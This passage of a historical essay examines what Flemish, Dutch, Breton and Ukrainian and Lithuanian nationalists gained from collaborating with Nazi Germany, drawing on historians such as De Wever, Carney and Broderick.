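Mussert had a title but no cabinet. Quisling did have one, though it lacked sovereignty. The difference was partly due to Quisling's better access to Hitler, who felt he owed him something for his part in the invasion of Norway. Until August 1942 Quisling could write to Hitler directly, while Mussert had to go through Seyss-Inquart and usually had to concede something first, as with the Dutch SS. Van den Berg calls Mussert's four wartime meetings with Hitler little more than formalities. Mussert was also at a disadvantage because Hitler already regretted Quisling's government by the time Mussert asked for his own.

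### The insurance policy

After the war Mussert defended himself by calling the NSB an insurance policy for the Dutch people. If Hitler had won, he argued, only the NSB could have saved the country from annexation. Germany lost, so nobody can test the claim directly, but the evidence is against it. In 1940 Hitler had reasons of his own to leave the Netherlands formally independent, among them the East Indies, which Japan conquered in early 1942. That February he asked his dinner guests why he should conquer a free country only to give it back its freedom, and said that whoever had shed blood also had the right to rule.

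Mussert may have had doubts himself. His secretary recalled that Mussert sometimes stood in front of his portrait of Hitler and asked aloud whether he could trust him. At his trial he still maintained that Hitler and Himmler had wanted different things. Van den Berg thinks Mussert could not accept any other view, because it would have meant that he had collaborated for nothing.

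## What did Flemish nationalists get?

Flemish nationalists got thousands of public posts and, from May 1941, a near-monopoly on party politics in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. Germany never guaranteed Flanders self-government, and in July 1944 Hitler told his closest officials that he meant to annex it.

The main nationalist party was the VNV, which Staf De Clercq had led since its foundation in 1933. It won about 15 per cent of the Flemish vote in 1939, so it was far stronger than Quisling's or Mussert's party. The party adopted self-rule as its immediate aim in 1936, though De Clercq called this only a stopping place (De Wever, *Greep naar de macht*, 1994). Like Mussert, he ultimately wanted a Greater Netherlands.

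### No second activism

Germany had also sought Flemish support during the First World War, when it made Dutch the language of Ghent University and split the Belgian administration into Flemish and Walloon halves. The Flemish nationalists who worked with the occupiers were known as activists. After Germany's defeat, Belgium reversed these measures, and its courts convicted the leading activists of treason.

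On 14 May 1940, four days after the German invasion, most of the VNV's leaders met in the parliament building in Brussels and agreed that there would be no second activism. De Wever doubts that De Clercq meant it. De Clercq had worked secretly with the Abwehr, German military intelligence, before the war, and by 27 May he was discussing with its officers how VNV members could help prevent sabotage in Belgian industry.

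On 3 June De Clercq met General Alexander von Falkenhausen, the head of the military administration, and Eggert Reeder, who ran its civil side. They told him that Hitler would decide the political future of Flanders after the war. In a memorandum he probably wrote soon afterwards, De Clercq still put the VNV, with its 30,000 male members, entirely at their disposal. He asked for an independent Flanders that would include Brussels and part of northern France, until a Greater Netherlands could be formed. One of his suggestions for French-speaking Wallonia was to move its inhabitants to France.

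The military administration showed no interest in these plans. In July it banned the VNV's newspaper from printing De Clercq's manifesto calling for union with the Netherlands. It accepted the party as a partner only after he had shelved the idea. On 10 November 1940 he publicly committed the VNV to Germany, though Germany had still given no political guarantee.

### Prisoners, offices and a party monopoly

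One of Germany's largest concessions to the Flemings came before this speech. In mid-July 1940 Hitler ordered the military administration to favour them as far as possible, to send their prisoners of war home, and to grant the Walloons nothing. By the usual estimates, about 100,000 Belgian soldiers, nearly all of them Flemish, had returned by early 1941. Some 65,000 others, mostly French-speaking, stayed in the camps until 1945. Germany released the Flemings whether or not they supported the VNV, because it was trying to win over one half of Belgium and divide it from the other. The releases were therefore not a reward for the party's help.

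The offices were more clearly a return for collaboration. As in the Netherlands, the ministers had left the country but the secretaries-general had stayed. According to *België in de Tweede Wereldoorlog. Deel 9*, the secretaries-general consulted jurists and other prominent Belgians in June 1940, who concluded that each secretary-general could exercise a minister's powers. The military administration pressed for VNV members and sympathisers to fill two of these posts and four provincial governorships. Victor Leemans took over economic affairs in August 1940, and Gerard Romsée the interior ministry the following spring.

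De Wever regards these appointments as the basis for the VNV's takeover of lower levels of government. Romsée's ministry supervised the municipalities, and he made many party members mayors. Thousands of members and sympathisers got public jobs under him, often replacing people who had been dismissed.

In May 1941 the VNV also absorbed two competitors, the authoritarian movement Verdinaso and the Flemish branch of Rex, Léon Degrelle's Belgian fascist party. The new organisation was called a "unity movement", as if the groups had merged, but De Wever describes an absorption under pressure from the military administration.

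Reeder needed the VNV to supply officials willing to work with him, which gave the party some bargaining power. Himmler complained in July 1944 that the party had often got its way with the military administration by threatening to withdraw its people, especially the mayors. Mussert never had that much influence over Seyss-Inquart. But the threat was useful only on matters within Reeder's authority, which did not include the future of Flanders.

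In August 1941, Reeder asked Frans Daels, a prominent Flemish nationalist, what could be done for the Flemings without disrupting the administration. Daels replied with thirteen demands. As *Greep naar de macht* summarises them, he wanted Germany to guarantee Flemish self-rule, permit cultural propaganda for a Greater Netherlands and begin turning Belgium into a federation. Germany never gave that guarantee. Daels stopped attending meetings of the VNV's leadership in February 1942 and later resigned from it.

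### The SS builds up DeVlag

The SS wanted to absorb Flanders into Germany, and it found a more willing partner in DeVlag, a German-Flemish cultural society. DeVlag's leader, Jef Van de Wiele, at first seemed harmless to the VNV. In the summer of 1940 he was collecting signatures for the reunification of the Netherlands, and a year later he still recognised the VNV as the only political movement in Flanders.

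DeVlag had German protectors from the beginning. One of its German members, who ran the cultural section of the occupiers' propaganda department, helped DeVlag bypass the military administration. According to De Wever, DeVlag had about 1,700 members in January 1941 and, by the military administration's estimate, 19,000 that autumn. Talks between the VNV and the SS failed during the summer. In November Gottlob Berger, Himmler's recruiting chief, became president of DeVlag.

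By January 1943 Van de Wiele had changed sides completely. In a book published that month he declared that there would be no Greater Dutch state because there must not be one. The German censors let DeVlag argue for annexation but suppressed the VNV's arguments for a Greater Netherlands.

Germany benefited from having two Flemish parties compete for its favour. On 18 April 1943 each held its own farewell ceremony for volunteers leaving for the eastern front, the VNV in Brussels and DeVlag in Antwerp. The volunteers were offered free trips and afternoon entertainment in Antwerp, and activists pasted over each other's posters. Hendrik Elias, the VNV's leader at the time, later compared the contest to the most wretched election campaigns before the war. He thought some Germans saw the rivalry as the best way to get the most volunteers.

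### The Flemish Legion

In 1941 the VNV began recruiting for the Flemish Legion, a separate unit to fight the Soviet Union. Many members hoped it would become the core of a Flemish army. De Clercq had made a contract with the SS about the unit, and by the usual accounts the party expected the men to serve under Flemish officers. But Germans commanded the legion, and there were many incidents in the training camps. In a letter that De Wever quotes, Elias complained that the SS had not kept the contract and that instructors taught the recruits that Dutch was only a German dialect and that the Flemings were not a people.

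In May 1943 Himmler dissolved the legion and put its men into a new Waffen-SS brigade called Langemarck, after a Flemish village where many German students had died in 1914. He also forbade the Flemings to serve in the same unit as Dutch volunteers. The SS does not seem to have consulted Elias, and the volunteers heard only of a military reorganisation.

The change also altered the men's obligations. They had sworn to obey Hitler as supreme commander in the fight against Bolshevism. The Waffen-SS oath called him leader of the Reich and did not mention Bolshevism, so the SS could now send them to any front.

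At the swearing-in on 9 November 1943, most of the men in the legion's old companies refused to raise their arms. One volunteer, Miel Geurts, estimated that 400 or 500 of the 2,360 Flemings present refused openly. Each man then had to sign in front of his superiors, and Geurts thought fewer than 200 still held out. Two days before the ceremony, the SS had removed five suspected leaders, who later ended up in a punishment unit. The protesters had secretly asked Elias for advice. When their messenger reported that Elias wanted them to take the oath, they assumed the messenger had given in to pressure and was lying. After the war Elias confirmed that he had given the order, because he believed further refusal would destroy them.

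### Elias asks for a guarantee

Elias, a politician from Ghent, succeeded De Clercq in October 1942. He met Berger a week after De Clercq's death. According to Berger, Elias threatened to withdraw the VNV's officials, and Berger answered by threatening to put 5 per cent of the party's agitators in a concentration camp. De Wever treats Berger's reports with great caution, because Berger wanted to discredit Elias and impress Himmler. Elias denied the whole exchange after the war, but in a letter of May 1943 he had recalled Berger threatening to break all resistance.

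In his first big speech as leader, on 20 December 1942, Elias asked for a Flemish state in a league of Germanic states. According to De Wever, the Flemish state would run its own internal affairs, while the league would deal mainly with foreign policy, defence and the economy. Elias clearly wanted the kind of recognition that Hitler had just given Mussert.

In the spring of 1943 he came under pressure from his own supporters. Jules Callewaert, a Dominican priest, wrote that the VNV's leaders were clenching their fists in their trouser pockets but did not dare stand up to Germany. He argued that a German victory was worthless to Flanders without a guarantee of independence, and that the party should therefore stop recruiting for the eastern front. He sent copies to sixty leading nationalists, and the letter soon circulated throughout Flanders.

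On 7 May Elias wrote to Reeder that people everywhere were asking what guarantee he could offer in return for their labour and blood. He had nothing to show them except his trust in Hitler, and he feared that Germany would throw his movement away like a "squeezed lemon". He wanted an official statement on the future of the Flemings, or at least a symbolic gesture such as a meeting with Hitler. He warned that the VNV would otherwise stop collaborating.

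Elias got another meeting with Berger, on 23 June, instead of one with Hitler. By his own account, Berger ended it by telling him "Sie spielen nicht mit" ("You're not playing along"), but gave him a pistol as a parting present. Van de Wiele had already seen Himmler in May.

On 14 August 1943 Elias broke with the SS and stopped actively recruiting for the Waffen-SS. He told Reeder that he could not urge his followers to sacrifice their lives while he was uncertain about his people's future. But the VNV kept its public offices and went on recruiting for other German formations, so Germany lost only part of the VNV's help. Himmler did not punish Elias, perhaps because SS recruiters told Himmler in October that DeVlag could not yet replace the VNV in finding volunteers.

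### The meeting with Himmler

By December 1943 Elias had concluded that the VNV had no political future without an understanding with the SS. Richard Jungclaus, Berger's representative in Brussels, reported that Elias was ready to submit unconditionally to Himmler's wishes, and even to resign or dissolve the party. Elias later accepted this report as accurate. On 15 December he wrote to Himmler that he no longer considered a Greater Dutch state essential, or even possible at present. He asked only for a guarantee that the Flemings would keep their language, culture and identity as a people. Berger told Himmler that Elias was surrendering.

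Elias and Himmler met on the night of 29 February 1944, on Himmler's special train to Salzburg, and again the next day. Van de Wiele travelled with Elias and attended the main discussion. No contemporary record survives, so De Wever relies almost entirely on a speech Elias gave to party officials in spring 1944 and on what the two Flemings said after the war.

| What Elias asked for | Himmler's reply |
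|---|---|
| Recognition of the Flemings as a people | He recognised only a Dutch language. From Dunkirk to the Memel, on the Lithuanian border, he saw a single Low German people |
| Self-rule for Flanders | A question for the future, but Germany would never give up the mouths of the Rhine, Meuse and Scheldt |
| An end to DeVlag's political role | The two movements should compete, so that the healthy one would win |

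Elias then offered to dissolve the VNV if Himmler preferred DeVlag. Himmler told him to fight on, saying whoever had the best nerves would win. Elias obtained a truce with DeVlag and the right to add "Flemish" to the name of the Langemarck brigade, which De Wever calls an empty promise. On 1 March Himmler secretly ordered Jungclaus and the head of the security police in Brussels to arrest Elias if he did not support the annexation policy.

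It is unclear what Elias expected from the meeting. Weeks earlier he had told Van de Wiele and Jungclaus that he wanted DeVlag out of politics, and he later said he had known beforehand that the talks would fail. De Wever suspects that Elias overestimated the power of rational argument and thought he could persuade Himmler in person.

### Two new German provinces

In January 1944 Hitler decided in principle to replace the military administration of Belgium and northern France with a civil one, once Germany had defeated the expected Allied invasion. He went ahead in July, although the Allies were already fighting in Normandy. On 12 July he told his officials that Germany's unalterable aim must be to gain permanent control of Belgium, preferably by dividing it into a Flemish and a Walloon Reichsgau, or province of the Reich. Himmler wanted members of DeVlag to gradually replace those of the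 VNV in the administration, and he hoped to conscript about 40,000 Flemings a year.

The new Reichskommissar, Josef Grohé, had hardly any time to carry this out. He asked Elias to propose candidates for secretary-general. By his own account, Elias refused unless Germany met the demands he had made to Himmler, which Grohé had no authority to grant. The Allies reached Brussels in early September.

In December 1944 Hitler announced the annexation of Flanders as a Reichsgau and made Van de Wiele its head. The SS had thus rewarded the Flemish party that asked for least, but by then Allied troops held almost all of Flanders and Van de Wiele was in exile in Germany.

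Degrelle did better for himself, though not for Wallonia, by accepting absorption into the Reich. His party, Rex, had been Belgian nationalist before the war and had lost most of its support by 1939. He fought on the eastern front with a Walloon legion and looked for a stronger patron than the military administration. On 17 January 1943 he declared that the Walloons were French-speaking Germanic people who claimed a place in the Germanic Reich. In May he noted "accord complet" ("complete agreement") in his diary after talks with Berger, and his legion soon joined the Waffen-SS. Himmler held him up as an example to Elias and Van de Wiele. In July 1944, however, Himmler described Degrelle to Hitler's officials as fickle but usable, and counted on 30,000 Walloon conscripts. Degrelle gained fame, military honours and, in December, the leadership of the Walloon Reichsgau, which was also in Allied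 hands.

### Why the VNV carried on

In 1940 De Clercq had an understandable reason to collaborate without a guarantee. Most Belgians thought Germany had won the war, and several other groups were competing to speak for Flanders. If Hitler was going to settle the question later, the party already in office seemed likely to have the best claim. De Wever is less generous, concluding that the VNV's desire for power was stronger than its principles.

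By 1943 the offices themselves had become a reason for the VNV to continue collaborating. If it had withdrawn its mayors and officials, it would have lost its only real gains and left DeVlag unopposed. Elias later claimed that if he had suddenly changed course when he became leader, the SS would have removed him and much of the party would have defected to the SS. In his 1947 memoirs he estimated that 80 per cent would have defected, but in a 1970 study he reduced the figure to half. De Wever doubts that the SS could have removed him against Reeder's wishes, or that so many members would have left. Many of them were demanding a tougher line against DeVlag.

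Like Mussert, Elias hoped that only Himmler, not Hitler, wanted annexation. In April 1943 Elias was still publicly praising Hitler's political genius and saying that he wanted cooperation between free peoples. The meeting of July 1944, which Elias did not attend, showed that Hitler and Himmler agreed about Flanders.

After the talks with Himmler, Elias consulted leading party members. According to De Wever, only the poet Wies Moens, among those known to have advised him, seems to have wanted to dissolve the party. In April and May 1944 Elias toured Flanders and told local officials that nobody in the VNV trusted Germany any longer. But Germany still had to win, he said, because the alternative was Bolshevik anarchy.

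Shared ideology probably mattered too. The VNV remained fiercely antisemitic under Elias, and according to De Wever its weekly was still attacking Jews on 2 September 1944. In 1943 Elias had publicly defended compulsory labour in Germany, one of the most hated measures of the occupation, so other Belgians were unlikely to accept the party back if it changed sides. The resistance was also shooting collaborators, and the volunteers at the front had signed on for the duration of the war.

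The leadership also drew up scenarios in which the VNV would take power without relying on a German promise. It would use armed formations, perhaps when German rule collapsed. But the occupiers had taken control of most of the units the party had recruited for, and its own militia was losing members. At the end of August 1944, De Wever writes, the party ordered every remaining militiaman to undergo military training.

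## Why did Germany drop the Breton nationalists?

Germany dropped the Breton nationalists mainly because they wanted to break up France, and the French government was far more useful to Germany than they were. For about six weeks in the summer of 1940, German officials freed prisoners for them, protected them and let them campaign for a Breton state, but there is no sign that anyone promised them one. In August the Germans suspended most of this support, though they allowed their party to survive.

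### A small party with German friends

Brittany, the peninsula in north-western France, was a separate duchy until 1532, and many of its people still spoke Breton, a Celtic language. The Parti national breton (PNB), founded in 1931, wanted independence. François Debauvais led the party, and its best-known writer was the architect Olier Mordrel. Carney's *Peuples et Frontières* (2021), a study of a journal that Mordrel founded, describes his growing admiration for Germany and his attempt to give the party a Breton version of the Nazi programme.

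The party's main German contact was Gerhard von Tevenar, a young Prussian whom the Abwehr had sent to Paris to approach France's minorities. Between 1935 and 1937 the PNB received more than 30,000 francs from the Abwehr. Tevenar also got Debauvais, who was ill, into a sanatorium in the Black Forest in exchange for information about French maritime installations. Alan Heusaff, who joined the party in 1938, later claimed that Germany had shipped 2.5 tons of arms and explosives to Brittany just before the war. Broderick quotes this claim in *The Breton Movement and the German Occupation 1940-44*, but it rests on Heusaff's word.

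These contacts probably gave the Bretons an exaggerated idea of their importance in Berlin. Carney argues that the alliance involved only a handful of outsiders on each side. Tevenar followed the founder of a tiny pagan church who dreamed of becoming priest-king of a new Reich. The journal had 72 subscribers. Otto Abetz, the future ambassador in Paris, was on its mailing list, but he had no interest in helping the Bretons during the war.

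France banned the PNB in October 1939. Debauvais and Mordrel fled to Germany, and in May 1940 a military court in Rennes sentenced them to death in their absence. They returned to Brittany after the German army occupied it.

### Pontivy, July 1940

The nationalists chose Pontivy, a town of 9,300 people in the middle of Brittany, for their first public act. The Germans had freed a group of Breton prisoners of war at the nationalist leaders' request, and a convoy brought them to the town on 29 June. Frélaut puts their number at nearly a hundred in *L'opposition des Pontivyens au «conseil national breton», juillet-août 1940* (2010), though another historian counts 58. Several went straight home, and about thirty stayed in the town's old castle, which the nationalists had taken over. The Germans also let a party member, Fred Moyse, approach at least one prisoner in Germany. This was the young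 Duke of Rohan, whose family owned the castle, and he turned Moyse down.

This was a small concession. *La Résistance bretonne et les Anglais* (Bougeard, 2013) reports that Germany held 137,000 prisoners from Brittany, so the convoy carried fewer than one in a thousand of them. Hitler does not seem to have given any general order for the Bretons like the one that freed the Flemish prisoners that month.

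On the afternoon of 3 July, Mordrel, Debauvais and two colleagues founded a Breton National Council in the castle courtyard. The police counted about 50 people there. The council's declaration called on Bretons to unite and create their own state, but it did not proclaim one. By the usual accounts, the Germans had forbidden them to do so.

That evening the nationalists paraded through the town behind a piper. A crowd followed them, booing and singing the Marseillaise. Mordrel remembered a woman in a traditional Breton headdress screaming at them, and wrote that he and his companions were appalled.

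Pontivy had reason to dislike the nationalists. The townspeople were proud of their monument to the Breton and Angevin delegates who had met there in 1790 and declared themselves French citizens. A dynamite attack badly damaged it in December 1938, and the townspeople blamed the nationalists. Police files suggest that the party had about forty members and sympathisers in the town, about ten of them active.

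For the rest of July the Germans protected the nationalists. A German propaganda official was in touch with them every day. The nationalists had 2,000 litres of petrol and some weapons in the castle, and the mayor could do nothing about either. When the Bishop of Quimper condemned separatism, German censors stopped a neighbouring diocese from printing his statement. On 14 July the party published 50,000 copies of the first issue of a weekly, *L'Heure bretonne*.

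Two weeks later, on the night of 28 July, the nationalists seized a 19-year-old who had been putting French flags on the monument, and beat him with fists and a riding crop. The next evening at least 2,000 people gathered outside the castle, including war veterans, communists and clergy. The president of a Catholic sports club that rented the castle had called his athletes there for a gymnastics lesson to reclaim it. The crowd threw stones and fetched a battering ram. The nationalists fired, slightly wounding four people, before German soldiers with fixed bayonets cleared the street.

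The Germans punished the townspeople first. They dissolved the sports club and later sent its president, a retired colonel, away as a prisoner of war. But they also began to distance themselves from the nationalists, who left the castle on 9 August for a manor in the countryside. Twelve days later the parish priest recovered the castle, on condition that nobody used it for political meetings.

### Werner Best's memorandum

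Some German officials had wanted to go much further. In mid-July Werner Best, an SS lawyer who was about to take charge of the administrative side of the military government in Paris, wrote a long memorandum in Berlin recommending Breton independence under German protection. He called Brittany the cornerstone of Germany's guard on the Atlantic. He thought that only Norway and Brittany were suitable bases for controlling the ocean, and that Brittany had the advantage of a people who wanted to leave France. He also thought Breton independence would help keep a future English state dependent on Germany.

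A historian later found the memorandum among the papers of the military administration in Paris. It shows what one well-placed official wanted, but it did not commit Germany to anything. Bougeard notes that not all Nazi diplomats and soldiers shared Best's view. Best also arrived in France in August 1940, the month the Germans suspended their support, and he seems to have been unable to restore it.

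The local commanders had already been evasive. When the castle's owner and tenant asked the German commander in Pontivy to make the nationalists leave, he referred them to his superior in Vannes, Colonel von Knauer, who sent them back to the French prefect. After the riot, the prefect offered to clear the castle and arrest the nationalists. Von Knauer asked him to wait and said he would deal with it himself. He may have been waiting for instructions from his superiors.

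### Why Vichy mattered more

Germany had been working with Pétain's government since the armistice in June. That government provided officials, police and money, and it kept the French fleet and colonies out of the war. Creating a Breton state would have put all of this at risk. The prospects for cooperation improved on the day of the Pontivy meeting, when British warships attacked the French fleet at Mers el-Kébir in Algeria. The meeting at Montoire cannot explain the German change of course, because it took place more than two months later.

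The PNB had very little to offer in comparison. Best wanted Brittany for its position, but the armistice had already put the whole Breton coast under German occupation, so the German navy could use Brest and Lorient without a Breton government's permission. By creating a Breton state, Germany would have lost a useful partner in Vichy and gained almost nothing. Leaving the question open also helped Germany, because the PNB's existence reminded Vichy that Germany could still break up France.

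Germany did offend Vichy that same summer over Alsace and the Moselle, but it wanted those territories for itself. It was apparently not willing to offend Vichy for a client.

Frélaut argues instead that the Germans dropped the nationalists because they realised how unpopular separatism was and how little they would gain from it. The timing supports this explanation, as the Germans suspended their help within days of having to rescue the nationalists from a crowd. Public opinion in Brittany was also unusually hostile to Germany. A German report of September 1940 found that much of the population, especially on the coast, was still completely confident of a British victory. Bougeard cites figures showing that Brittany had 5.5 per cent of the French population but provided 17 per cent of the French citizens who joined de Gaulle's Free French by July 1943.

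Unpopularity alone did not rule a party out, however. Quisling's party also had very little support, but Germany turned to it once talks with the Norwegian King and parliament had failed. In France, Germany had an agreement with an established government from the start, so it never needed to fall back on people like Mordrel. Popular support would not have been enough to win the Bretons a state either. The Flemish VNV had far more of it and no Belgian government at home to compete with, but it received only offices. Germany wanted to drop the PNB because Vichy was useful, and the party's weakness probably made that easy.

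### What the party kept

The PNB still gained something from German toleration. It remained active in the occupied zone and kept its newspaper, and by the usual accounts its officials received travel permits and petrol. Germany also protected its members from the French authorities. On 11 August 1940, French gendarmes arrested Moyse and another nationalist for stealing a halberd from the Duke of Rohan's castle at Josselin. The day before, the two had driven drunk through Pontivy, threatening to blow up houses. A German officer took them to Rennes, and a French report noted that the German army was protecting them.

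The Breton language benefited too. Two German professors of Celtic studies, Leo Weisgerber and Ludwig Mühlhausen, promoted it for the occupation authorities, and the first Breton-language radio broadcasts began. Broderick thinks this was due more to the two men's enthusiasm than to German policy.

Carney concludes that Germany gave the party only enough support to keep it spreading propaganda and supplying agents for use against the Resistance. This is consistent with Rubio Caballero's *Nazismo alemán y Emsav bretón (1933-1945)* (2013), which gives Germany's wish for allies inside France as part of the usual explanation for the alliance.

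Mordrel's open separatism did not suit this arrangement. By the usual accounts, he lost the leadership in December 1940 under German pressure and had to leave Brittany for a time. *Le nationalisme breton face à ses fantômes* (Carney, 2023) describes his successor, Raymond Delaporte, as a serious, rather home-loving Catholic with a talent for organisation. Delaporte had publicly condemned Mordrel's racism in 1937. Debauvais had sided with Mordrel at the time, largely because Mordrel brought Tevenar's support.

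Delaporte stopped demanding immediate independence and tried to avoid an open fight with Vichy, which was encouraging Breton folklore and regional identity as long as nobody questioned French unity. But the party continued to collaborate under him, and *L'Heure bretonne* published antisemitic articles in 1941, 1942 and 1943.

### The Bezen Perrot

The most radical nationalists thought Delaporte too cautious. Their leader, Célestin Lainé, had been training a small secret force since the 1930s, hoping it would become the army of a Breton state. On 11 November 1943 he signed an agreement with Hartmut Pulmer, the head of the SS security service (SD) in Rennes. The agreement put Lainé's men under Pulmer's authority and split the Breton movement.

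In December a member of the Resistance shot dead Jean-Marie Perrot, a priest and Breton activist, and Lainé's men named their unit the Bezen Perrot ("Perrot Unit") after him. The unit later claimed it was formed in response to the murder, but Ouest-France (2024), in an interview, dates the decision to form it to November, before Perrot's death.

The unit was small. Broderick puts its strength at about 80, while Ouest-France reports that 66 people passed through it. *Yannick Botrel, Le Bezen Perrot (1943–1945)* (Roser, 2025), a review of a recent book on the unit, gives only an upper limit of 100 to 150 members. Its members wore Waffen-SS uniforms from the end of March 1944.

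Lainé told his men they would be fighting for Brittany against France. In practice they guarded German buildings and helped the SD hunt the Resistance, so they were often fighting other Bretons. According to Roser, they interrogated and tortured prisoners and executed some. They also arrested Jews. One former member recalled being sent in January 1944 to fetch an elderly Jewish woman in Rennes and take her to the SD.

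Lainé does not seem to have received any political commitment in return. In May 1944 Mühlhausen, by then an SS officer, reported on plans to recruit more Bretons for the French Waffen-SS. He wrote that Germany could not promise them a special status in relation to France or protection for their culture, and that recruiting was unlikely to succeed without such an incentive.

Almost fifty years later, Broderick sent an account of this report to Heusaff, a former officer of the unit. Heusaff replied that it agreed with what he and his comrades had known at the time: "nothing was promised us". He thought the Germans had not abandoned the Bretons either, but had been waiting for the war to end before settling anything.

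The unit retreated with the German army and reached Tübingen, in south-western Germany, in December 1944. There, on the first anniversary of its naming, the Germans gave medals to its wounded and promoted about twenty of its members. Lainé became a second lieutenant.

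## Did nationalists in Eastern Europe get independence after the invasion of 1941?

No nationalist movement in the Soviet territories that Germany conquered got an independent state. Lithuanians and Ukrainians each proclaimed one within nine days of the invasion of 22 June 1941, but neither government was functioning by early August.

Unlike the Bretons, these nationalists did not have to compete with an established government for German favour. Germany was trying to destroy the Soviet state, so they could reasonably think it shared their aims, and the creation of Slovakia and Croatia seemed to show that Hitler would accept new states.

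### What Germans told the exiles

The Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN) and its forerunner had worked with German military intelligence, the Abwehr, since the 1920s. According to Rossoliński-Liebe (2015), in *The Fascist Kernel of Ukrainian Genocidal Nationalism*, the forerunner financed itself in that decade by spying for the Abwehr and other countries' intelligence services. The OUN split in 1940, and most of its younger and more violent members followed Stepan Bandera into the OUN-B.

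By 1941 the cooperation was close. A file compiled by the CIA (1961) describes an OUN-B office in Vienna responsible for contact with the Abwehr. The Ukrainian who ran it later died in a German concentration camp. The Abwehr also set up two battalions of Ukrainians, Nachtigall and Roland. According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *10 myths about the Ukrainian Insurgent Army. Myth #4*, an account sympathetic to the OUN, the nationalists saw these units as the core of a future army and wanted political control over them.

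The Abwehr wanted scouts, saboteurs and interpreters, and it had no authority to recognise a state. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Proclamation of Ukrainian statehood, 1941*, Germany and the OUN-B had no agreement. The OUN-B seems to have known how weak its position was. On 23 June 1941 it sent the Reich Chancellery a memorandum, quoted by Ukraine Crisis Media Center, warning that Ukrainians would welcome German troops at first but might turn against them if Germany did not restore Ukrainian statehood. There was also a precedent from March 1939, when Carpatho-Ukraine, the eastern tip of Czechoslovakia, declared independence and asked for German protection, and Hitler let Hungary take it.

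Kazys Škirpa, Lithuania's former envoy in Berlin, founded the Lithuanian Activist Front (LAF) there in November 1940, a few months after the Soviet Union annexed his country. He had contacts in German intelligence and the army, but no one had made him any political promises.

Even Rosenberg, the leading Nazi most receptive to Eastern European nationalist movements, did not intend to restore the independence of Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. His instructions for the Baltic countries, drafted in spring 1941, called for a protectorate that Germany would later absorb.

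### The conference of 16 July 1941

On 16 July Hitler spent an afternoon discussing the conquered land with Göring, Rosenberg, Martin Bormann, Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel of the high command, and Hans Lammers, the head of the Reich Chancellery. The surviving record, Nuremberg document L-221, is unsigned. According to a trial transcript on PHDN, American counter-intelligence captured it, and the prosecution attributed it to Bormann because his initials were at the top of the first page.

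*Martin Bormann's Minutes of a Meeting at Hitler's Headquarters* records Hitler's complaint about a Vichy newspaper that had called the invasion Europe's war, which he took as a hint that other countries expected a share of the gains. He said Germany should not announce its aims, because declarations were superfluous when it could do anything, but only where it had power. It should tell the inhabitants that it had occupied the area to provide order, food and transport, and "emphasize that we are liberators". Meanwhile, it should secretly prepare the final settlement, as he intended that Germany would never leave.

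Hitler said that Germany had treated Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium in exactly the same way. So Quisling, Mussert and the Flemish leaders failed to get a statement about the future because Germany was deliberately withholding one.

Hitler's plans did not allow for new states in the areas where nationalists were strongest. The whole Baltic region and the formerly Austrian part of Galicia, whose main city was Lviv, were to become part of the Reich. Germany would also annex the Crimea, remove its inhabitants and settle it with Germans, and the oil region around Baku would become a military colony. Hitler even wanted to prepare to annex Finland "as a federated state", though Finnish troops were fighting alongside his own.

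Hitler also laid down an "iron principle" that only Germans could carry arms, and he named Ukrainians and Cossacks among those who could not. He thought enlisting subject peoples might look easier at first, but that Germany would regret it. Most nationalists hoped to earn a state by raising an army and fighting beside Germany, and this principle ruled that out.

Rosenberg suggested encouraging Ukrainian culture and some efforts towards independence. Göring replied that securing food came first. Hitler then chose Erich Koch, who despised Ukrainians, as Reichskommissar for Ukraine, over Rosenberg's objections.

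### The proclamation in Lviv

German troops entered Lviv on 30 June, and Bandera's deputy, Yaroslav Stetsko, arrived the same day. That evening he told a hastily called meeting of 50 to 200 residents that the OUN-B was proclaiming a Ukrainian state. According to the text quoted in Himka's *The Lviv Pogrom of 1941*, the state would "collaborate closely with National Socialist Greater Germany". Rossoliński-Liebe points out that the proclamation resembled the Croatian one of April 1941. Stetsko also wrote to Hitler, Mussolini, Franco and Pavelić to announce the new state.

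The OUN-B kept secret its plan to proclaim a Ukrainian state, because the Gestapo would probably have stopped it. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, the organisers hoped that Germany would accept a state that already existed, or that the proclamation would at least give Ukrainians something to rally around if Germany turned against them.

It looked to people in Lviv as if Germany had already agreed. Nachtigall had marched in wearing German uniforms, a German officer addressed the meeting, and the OUN-B controlled the radio for about three days. Metropolitan Andrei Sheptytsky, the head of the Greek Catholic Church, gave the government his blessing. He withdrew it once it became clear that the OUN-B had misled people about its relations with the Germans and other matters.

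On 3 July Ernst Kundt, a German official in Kraków, told Bandera that Germany did not regard the Ukrainians as allies. The next day, according to another article in the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, the German police banned publication of the proclamation. The Germans detained Bandera and on 12 July took Stetsko to Berlin for "discussions". But they delayed mass arrests of OUN-B members until mid-September, when they had occupied most of Ukraine. The delay was consistent with Hitler's advice not to make enemies before it was necessary.

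The leaders refused to revoke the proclamation. Their *Memorandum of the OUN (Bandera) on the terms of cooperation*, dated 14 August 1941, answered a German demand that they dissolve the government. In it, they recalled that their movement had always sought to work with Germany because it believed Germany would support an independent Ukraine. This report counts that belief as a hope.

Center for Urban History's *OUN* gives several reasons for Germany's refusal, including distrust of the OUN-B, better relations with its rivals under Andrii Melnyk, and a wish to exploit the conflict between Poles and Ukrainians. The first two may explain why the Germans acted against Bandera, but not why no Ukrainian group got a state. Melnyk's followers were considering a proclamation of their own in Kyiv, and the Germans arrested several of them too.

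In early August Germany attached eastern Galicia to the General Government, Hans Frank's territory in central Poland. Most of the rest of occupied Ukraine went to Koch or stayed under the army. Ukrainian nationalists had wanted above all to unite their people in one state, and Germany had divided them again. In Galicia the Germans worked with Volodymyr Kubiiovych, whose Ukrainian Central Committee did not claim to be a government. It spread German propaganda, took over Jewish property and later helped to recruit an SS division.

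Bandera and Stetsko spent most of the next three years in Sachsenhausen concentration camp as privileged prisoners. A few hundred ordinary members of their organisation were in other camps. According to a transcript on PHDN, a former Abwehr section head, apparently Erwin Lahousen, told the Nuremberg court that a large proportion of the Abwehr's Ukrainian contacts had ended up in German camps. Germany released Bandera in September 1944, when it had lost almost all of Ukraine. He then helped the Germans mobilise Ukrainians until February 1945.

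### The pogrom in Lviv

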